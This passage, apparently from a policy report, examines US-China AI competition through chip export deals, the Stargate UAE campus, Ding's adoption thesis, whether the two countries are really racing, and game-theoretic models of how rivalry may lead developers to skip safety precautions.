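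A selected consortium still has to find a customer. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration not to use the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The risk is obvious, since Microsoft and IBM had been selling abroad for decades without it. For sellers, the programme's most valuable benefit is probably faster licence reviews. These became more valuable in November, when Washington began to require chip licences for five more countries. The same rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

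The largest deal announced that month was with Qatar, though the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not describe it as part of the exports programme. The department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, of which 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 to American companies operating data centres in Qatar. The operators must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are. A year earlier, the department had approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for each of two companies, the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Actual deliveries may be much smaller than these limits.

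American developers also sell services in the region. On 2 November OpenAI and G42 announced a multi-year partnership with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which expects to plan an oilfield's development in hours instead of months, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Stargate UAE

The most ambitious American AI project abroad is a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced in May 2025. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

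The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. In late October it was unclear how far construction had got, but an industry report in November still put the opening before the end of the year, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* records two partly constructed buildings and no operating capacity. This is weak evidence of the site's current state, because the latest satellite image in Epoch's directory is from November 2025.

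Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will be ready in early 2028, with computing power equal to about two million H100 chips. That would be more than four times the combined processing performance of the 600,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026. The gigawatt would also triple the Emirates' data-centre capacity, which Al Bayan puts at 476 megawatts. At full load, it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. The Emirates are building solar, battery and gas plants to supply it.

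Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in a video. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that officials would probably spread the remaining four gigawatts over several sites, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the chips would protect them better but make them less useful for training a frontier model, which works best when the chips are close together.

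### What China offers abroad

A foreign company can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it without signing a contract with its developer. Graylin put the price of access to Chinese models in spring 2026 at about a tenth that of comparable American ones. The discount may not last, since Kimi K3's price in July was already much closer to American prices.

Chinese companies eventually want to sell complete systems too, according to Graylin. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* notes that Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. But its best AI chips are scarce, and Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand chips of an older model. As long as Chinese developers are short of computing power, exporting Huawei's Ascend chips leaves them with fewer to use.

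### Five gains that exporters hope for

Exports earn revenue, but how much of it pays for better models depends on the product. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so a chip sold to Qatar mostly replaces a sale to another buyer. A foreign subscriber to Claude or Kimi brings in extra money if the developer has the computing power to serve them. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, though it did not say how much those users paid. MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, according to Graylin. Leading American developers still get more money from investors than from customers. Anthropic's listing raised more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

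Exporters also hope to set technical standards. A standard ties customers to its owner only if rivals cannot easily copy it. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which is one reason moving to another make of chip is slow and expensive. OpenAI's format for API requests also became a standard, but DeepSeek and many other rivals now accept it, so a customer can often leave OpenAI by changing a few lines of code. Buyers can also reduce their dependence on any one chipmaker by using software that runs on several makes of chip.

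The supplier of a hosted service may also receive valuable data. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek's app had passed users' information to a company affiliated with ByteDance. There are similar concerns about American suppliers. The same year, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. Businesses can usually get a contract that forbids training on their data. China's most popular AI export, open-weight models, gives developers much less data than a chatbot would, because buyers can run the models on their own machines without sending the developer anything.

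The clearest evidence of political influence comes from the bargaining before a sale. Reuters reports that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. But the Emirates did not cut every tie, since Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, according to Al Bayan. Exported models may also influence users through their answers. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did, but it did not measure whether this changed users' minds. To address this, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

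A supplier has leverage over a dependent buyer only as long as the buyer cannot replace the supplier. If it demands a concession that would hurt the buyer more than switching, it should expect to lose the customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with a large Russian shareholder, because of European sanctions. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Other Indian companies saw how suddenly a foreign supplier could cut off service, which gave them a reason to prepare alternatives.

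Replacing a data centre takes years, so chips give a supplier more leverage than access to a model does. But Washington cannot easily recover chips already abroad, so its main threat is to refuse to sell the next generation. The host country also gains leverage because the data centres are on its territory. China relied on American chips but still invested heavily in replacing them, as a GZERO Media column points out. A smaller country would find it much harder to replace them, but it can buy from both the United States and China.

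An open-weight model gives its developer the least leverage, because users keep their copies. The developer can only withhold the next version, and users can then switch to another company's open model.

### Ding's case for adoption over invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that adopts general-purpose technologies across its whole economy gains the most. He thinks this matters more than dominating new industries and collecting the profits, which is the common explanation for a country's rise. He also thinks governments overrate being first. Adoption takes decades because each industry has to develop its own machines, methods and skills around the technology.

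Ding tests his theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery in many trades. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States used machine tools and standardised parts in far more of its manufacturing and became the leading economic power. Late in the twentieth century, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States stayed ahead economically because its businesses used computers more widely and its universities trained more software engineers.

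Ding argues that the common factor is "skill infrastructure", the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant inventors cannot replace them. But with only three cases, other explanations are possible. The United States, for example, also had a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials before 1914.

Ding uses "diffusion capacity" for a country's ability to spread technology through its economy, which this report calls adoption. In a 2023 article, he separated indicators from the Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, into those that measure invention and those that measure adoption, such as access to information technology and links between universities and business. China ranked about 14th on average in invention but about 47th in adoption. Ding concluded that most assessments exaggerate China's technological power because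 they are based on patents, papers and leading companies.

These rankings predate ChatGPT, and an average of ranks hides large differences between industries. China's low use of cloud computing fits Ding's conclusion, but its driverless taxis and factories do not. According to Graylin, those factories account for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. Ding's argument may fit armed forces better, because a lead of a few months is of little use to a military that cannot put new models into service that quickly. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, because certifying a newer one takes so long.

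If Ding is right, much of the benefit of exported AI goes to the buyer. A hospital in Jakarta that uses an American or Chinese model well makes Indonesia more productive, while the exporting country is paid for the service. A government that wants national strength would then do better to train its own workforce than to win every contract abroad.

AI that automates research could undermine this argument. An AI system might help build its successor, which a steam engine could not do. A developer could then use its best model internally before selling it, and improve faster than rivals who have only the previous version. If automated research sped up progress at the frontier from 15 to 60 index points a year, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 30 points instead of 7.5, perhaps enough for new weapons or discoveries that the follower could not match. AI might also supply the engineering skills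 whose scarcity slowed adoption in Ding's cases.

Automated research would still need chips, electricity and experiments, and a new drug or aircraft would still need physical trials. Ding's argument holds as long as these requirements limit progress more than a lack of ideas does. His cases cannot show how long that will be, because people did the research in all of them.

### Who uses AI, and whose models?

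Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64 per cent and Singapore second with 61, though neither country has a leading frontier developer. The United States ranked 24th with 28 per cent. These figures support Ding's distinction between invention and adoption, but they do not show whether users became more productive.

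Estimates of the share of people in China who use AI depend heavily on the method. Microsoft put it at about 16 per cent, using data about its own products and adjusting for people who don't use them. That adjustment is difficult in China, where most people use Chinese apps. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population.

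Eurostat found that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania. The US Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of American firms used it late that year, but its survey includes smaller firms and asks only about the previous two weeks.

Chinese models lead on several measures of open-weight use. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models received 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, while American models received 16 per cent. Graylin reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese.

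| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | China 17%, US 16% (year to August 2025) | Requests for model files, including repeated automatic ones | Whether anyone used the model |
| Qwen downloads | Over 700 million (spring 2026) | All versions, old and small ones included | Number of users |
| Models built on Qwen | Over 180,000 (spring 2026) | Published adaptations | Private adaptations; quality |
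| OpenRouter ranking | Four of the top six Chinese (April 2026) | Tokens passing through one service | Direct sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

All four measures favour cheap or downloadable models. They omit a bank's use of Anthropic's models under a direct contract, but can count ten downloads when one programmer reinstalls Qwen ten times. The figures show that Chinese developers supply much of the open-model market, but are weak evidence of those developers' share of AI revenue or of the share of important work done with their models.

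Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek's share of use in 2025 was highest in China, at 89 per cent, followed by Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. DeepSeek was also unusually popular in much of Africa, where a free service is attractive. Graylin calls Chinese open models the de facto platform for national AI projects across the developing world, but he does not count those projects.

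### What third countries can choose

Free models give countries without a frontier developer a good starting point for building their own. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier ones on American models such as Meta's Llama. Starting from an existing model let it spend its budget on Indonesian, Thai and Tamil text instead of on teaching a new model mathematics and programming. Smaller companies can do the same, but the free models make it harder for them to persuade investors to pay for training from scratch.

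A country that never trains large models will have few people able to do so if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. South Korea has tried to preserve this skill through its contest for a national model. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its entry used a component from Qwen to process images. Officials wanted proof that Korean engineers could build the whole system, even though reusing the component made commercial sense.

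A country that buys from both American and Chinese suppliers is exposed to both governments' rules. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement within a day, shortly after the United States had warned that using such chips might break American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also lets the Commerce Secretary extend Malaysia's new licence requirement to other countries. Buying from Chinese suppliers may bring restrictions too, since China's draft rules would let its government control transfers of unpublished model technology.

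For many countries the safest combination is probably a Chinese open-weight model running on American chips in a domestic data centre. The Chinese government cannot take back the model, neither the model developer nor the chip developer receives the data, and the chips keep working if the US government refuses to license more. Some governments will not want to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work. They can use an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which offers the same independence but performs somewhat worse. Either way, the country has to wait for the developer to release the next model, and a customer that needs the best model available still has to rent it from the company that built it.

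## Are the United States and China in a race?

The United States and China would be in a race only if both sought the same goal, the first to reach it would gain a large advantage, and each was speeding up because of the other, not simply because AI is useful or profitable. People who believe there is a race usually name the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or *superintelligence*, which means AI far more capable than any human.

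### The case that there is a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would be worth twenty years of ordinary progress. The American-led coalition had roughly that lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 soldiers, while the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 soldiers.

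Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a lead of months might be decisive if AI systems improved their successors fast enough. On most broad tests in 2026, Chinese models were four to eight months behind. If military technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, that lag would equal three to seven years of progress at the normal rate.

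He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", without claiming that China was already racing, and admitted that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions. He argued that once China tried, it could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms, so Washington should prepare for an all-out Chinese effort.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. Its top recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. The US government has not created such a programme. The Genesis Mission has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to science.

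President Trump talks about AI as if there were a single prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that America will keep leading China.

The best evidence that anyone in China has the same goal comes from a company, Alibaba. At its annual cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a beginning. He described a path to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu also said that Alibaba would add to its 380-billion-yuan investment plan.

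### How much would arriving first be worth?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. When one country develops a new capability, the other develops it a little later and the competition continues. They argue that a military lead could last only if the leader conquered its rival, destroyed its ability to do AI research, or threatened it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson say that politicians who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

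A race can exist without a finish line, as it did when Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914. It only needs a goal that is worth much more to whoever reaches it first. AI that can improve itself might be such a goal, and Arbel and Tokson accept that it is the best case for a lasting lead. They still doubt it, because returns usually diminish and progress would soon depend on factories and electricity. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems start improving themselves.

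Whether rivals catch up depends on how soon AI self-improvement runs into diminishing returns. Suppose each side's AI doubles in capability every three months once it can improve itself, and the follower reaches that point six months after the leader. The leader stays four times as capable for as long as the doubling continues. The follower catches up only if the leader's progress slows, and nobody yet knows how soon that would happen.

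Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge spreads to competitors, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its pursuers, as OpenAI's o1 did for DeepSeek. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories, enormous investment and skills that are hard to write down, all of which are harder to copy than AI methods.

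Frontier AI needs both kinds of knowledge, however. A training method may leak within months, but the best chips for running it at scale are made with lithography machines that China cannot buy. Leaks are a good reason to expect China to stay only months behind, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months may be decisive.

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the step from better AI to military victory. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to a network, so superhuman hacking might not disable them. The leading country would also have to build and test its drones and interceptors, and a rival that saw this might attack before they were ready.

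In a partly comparable case, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. Aschenbrenner could reply that a handful of early bombs gave America much less power than superintelligence would. The technology writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, does not believe in a decisive advantage. He prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", by which he means building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use AI well.

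A decisive advantage would therefore require AI that improves itself very quickly, factories that can turn its designs into weapons almost as quickly, and a rival that fails to react in time. This combination is possible, but there is no current evidence that it is likely. Governments may still race for such an advantage if they believe they can get it, even if they cannot.

### Do both countries want the same thing?

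*The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, argues most directly that the United States and China are not in a race. Kahl divides the competition into several parts, including the best models, computing power, technical standards, and AI in physical machines such as robots and vehicles. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, but Chinese companies may do better at spreading cheaper models and putting AI into factories. Kahl expects each country to lead in some areas, with no overall winner.

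Kahl's argument is against a single race, but it allows for several. He and Mitre counted at least five in an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including a race to innovate. If Aschenbrenner is right, the race to innovate would matter far more than the rest, because a country with superintelligence could use it to design better robots and cheaper models too. Kahl's view fits a world in which AI keeps improving without a jump to superintelligence.

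American officials disagree about the goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. The administration's new term, "Super Intelligence", does not clarify the goal, because officials now use it for all AI.

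China's official plans barely mention AGI, and only as something to explore. The country's main planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. Transformer adds that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outperforms people. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, but there might be other signs of it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission.

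Chinese developers have not gone silent in this way, and Moonshot AI even published the weights of Kimi K3. A state that saw its best models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy and control in AI development than in the nuclear arms race.

Secrecy is increasing, however. Beijing has issued travel advice to AI leaders and drafted controls on unpublished models. But governments also protect valuable industries this way without expecting superintelligence, so these measures are only weak evidence of a race to build it.

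China's handling of chips is better evidence, because it requires China to give something up. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. China's planned national computing network would not gather the best chips for one training run. Beijing has also kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington approved for China. It would probably have let them in if it expected a decisive contest within a few years, though putting its own chip industry first may be reasonable if it expects the contest to last for decades.

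China's spending also suggests limited ambition, though it is harder to interpret. Z.ai had raised around $2 billion from investors, including its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. That is roughly $27 billion a year, under 4 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, and it covers the whole supply chain. But Chinese companies may be spending less because they cannot get enough chips or capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would not make sense for them under these conditions. They might do so if they had more chips.

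The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba rents out computing power, so its chief executive, Eddie Wu, also had a commercial reason to say so, as do executives in California who make similar speeches. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that true general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world.

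The evidence shows that some Chinese companies share the goal of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that the Chinese government has adopted it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right for now, though it could change.

### Does each side speed up because of the other?

American politicians say the two countries are in a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Transformer cites a report that members of President Biden's team had calculated their every move to keep China from getting ahead. But the Biden administration's main measure was to restrict chip exports, which slows China down without making American models better.

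American companies do the most to speed up AI development, and they mainly fear each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the actual race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. If every Chinese developer closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still lose customers and researchers to Anthropic and Google whenever it fell behind, so it would have little reason to slow down. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The race between companies is much easier to document.

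The US government has acted inconsistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to reach superintelligence first would not have repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed sales of the H200 to China. The US rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad looks more like racing, as does the growth in the Pentagon's request for AI funding, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But even $1.8 billion is less than the four big technology companies planned to invest on an average day in 2026.

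China's reaction to the United States is clearest in chips and efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and how developers there adapted with permitted chips, better software and models that need less compute. American policy therefore probably sped up some Chinese work, but any country cut off from an important supply would look for substitutes, whether or not it believed in superintelligence. The two governments do respond to each other in chips, while the evidence on frontier models mostly shows companies responding to their competitors, at home and abroad.

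### How companies used the story of a race

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to influence American policy. In an article for Transformer based largely on the study, Lu draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and OpenAI's written advice to the government. She traces the practice to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and American defence contractors and technology companies began citing that goal.

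Companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for many different things. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon budget. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

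Politicians and companies have also used the story of a race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia have both invoked it in their dispute over chip controls. The Biden administration used it to justify restrictions on exports to China, and the Trump administration has used it to justify fewer rules at home and more sales abroad. Since it can support both sides of the main policy dispute, its use is little evidence of what China is doing.

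These examples show what companies said and stood to gain, but they cannot show how much the companies changed policy, because officials had their own reasons to worry about China, including its growing military. The critics have interests too. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think-tanks that seem to have shaped Biden's approach, though the article criticises ideas that its funder helped to spread.

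Technology companies can benefit from warning that China is racing and still be right. Their warnings are weak evidence, though, if they would probably give them even without a race. If they were equally likely to warn of a race whether or not there was one, the warnings should not change an official's estimate at all. Chinese assurances that China is not racing deserve the same caution, because Beijing wants to avoid further restrictions.

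This is why outsiders can learn more from Beijing's refusal of useful chips than from speeches. For the same reason, Aschenbrenner's finances do not settle the argument about his essay. After publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. His investments may be the reason he promotes the idea, or a result of his believing it.

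### How a belief in a race can start one

If Washington thinks China is racing and speeds up, Beijing may see a threat and speed up too, which would then seem to confirm Washington's view. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of an AI race could start this kind of cycle.

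The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in the 1930s. A simplified version is

Country's effort = its own motives + reaction × the effort it thinks its rival is making

A country's "own motives" are the effort it would make without a rival, and its "reaction" is how strongly it responds to the effort it believes a rival is making. Suppose each country's own motives are worth 1 and its reaction is 0.5. China does not feel threatened at first, so its effort is 1, but American officials believe it is 3. The United States raises its own effort to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If China then starts to respond, its effort rises to 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25, which is most of the way to the level American officials had wrongly believed it was at.

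Even if both sides then judge each other correctly, each settles at 2 rather than returning to 1, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With a reaction of 0.9, each would settle at 10, and with a reaction of 1 or more, their levels would keep rising indefinitely. Nobody has measured these values for AI, but the model shows why correcting a mistaken belief late may not undo its effects.

The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable model for the commission's proposal, because it began as a race against a programme that hardly existed. Scientists urged the American government to act because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet bomb programme into an all-out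 effort, which gave America a real competitor. The Soviet Union might well have built the bomb anyway, but probably not so soon.

American talk of a race may already be affecting debate in China. The technology scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A single remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed, but it illustrates how foreign threats can weaken domestic arguments for caution.

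Aschenbrenner would reply that China will see the value of powerful AI, whatever Americans say about it, once AI systems do the work of many engineers and earn enormous revenues. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless advise Washington not to provoke a contest that China has not clearly joined. Following their advice could still delay a race if Beijing reacts to American threats as well as to AI progress. It would help much less if Beijing has already decided to race in secret. But such an effort would be hard to hide for long, since it would probably require moving huge numbers of scarce chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies that use them to serve customers.

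## Does rivalry make developers take more risk?

Developers who fear a rival may speed up, but this adds danger mainly when they do so by skipping precautions, such as testing a model before release or stopping work after an accident. Nobody can rerun the development of AI without competitors to see whether it would be safer, so most research on the question uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

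### Safety as a cost in speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so

Score = capability − safety

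The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

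Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, which makes winning worth slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level that does not tempt the follower to overtake, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

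With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would overtake it, because staying behind would be worth 0.3 to the follower, while winning with a safety level just under 0.4 would be worth almost 0.4. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The follower never wins in this model, and the leader takes risks only because the follower could overtake it.

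Followers may be less willing to take risks than this suggests. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another game-theoretic analysis, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

Teams can also reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If both teams pledge half and value the donations fully, no matter which team makes them, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to 0.5, and the leader's safety in the example doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The problem is worse between states, because no court could make the winner pay.

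### When knowing more makes rivals less careful

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. The wider the range, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Width of capability range | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
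|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know either team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it has less reason to do so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both capabilities are public, teams take risks if their capabilities are close. The percentages in the first row are high because full safety lowers a team's score by one point, as much as the largest possible difference in capability. They show how the risk changes with the conditions, but they are not estimates of the actual danger from AI.

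In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the score determine only the probability of winning:

Probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, but a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. As m approaches infinity, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

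Information about a rival can lower or raise risk. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge as long as m, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is below about 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Above that threshold, public knowledge is more dangerous.

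Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War history to illustrate how accurate information about a rival can either calm a race or start one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Accurate information could have calmed that contest. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, started one by revealing that the two countries were close. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the theory, and the cases are better evidence that governments sped up than that they gave up safety.

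The atomic bomb is a closer match. Physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the contest had become more decisive. The Americans went ahead with the first test in 1945 although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown was improbable.

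American and Chinese AI developers can test each other's released models and know that they are only months apart. That knowledge is dangerous if a lead of months decides the contest, but if it doesn't, hiding capabilities would probably increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, since each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This scenario fits AI better than one in which only the winner's system matters, because several companies already run powerful models.

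### Rivals who can respond to each other

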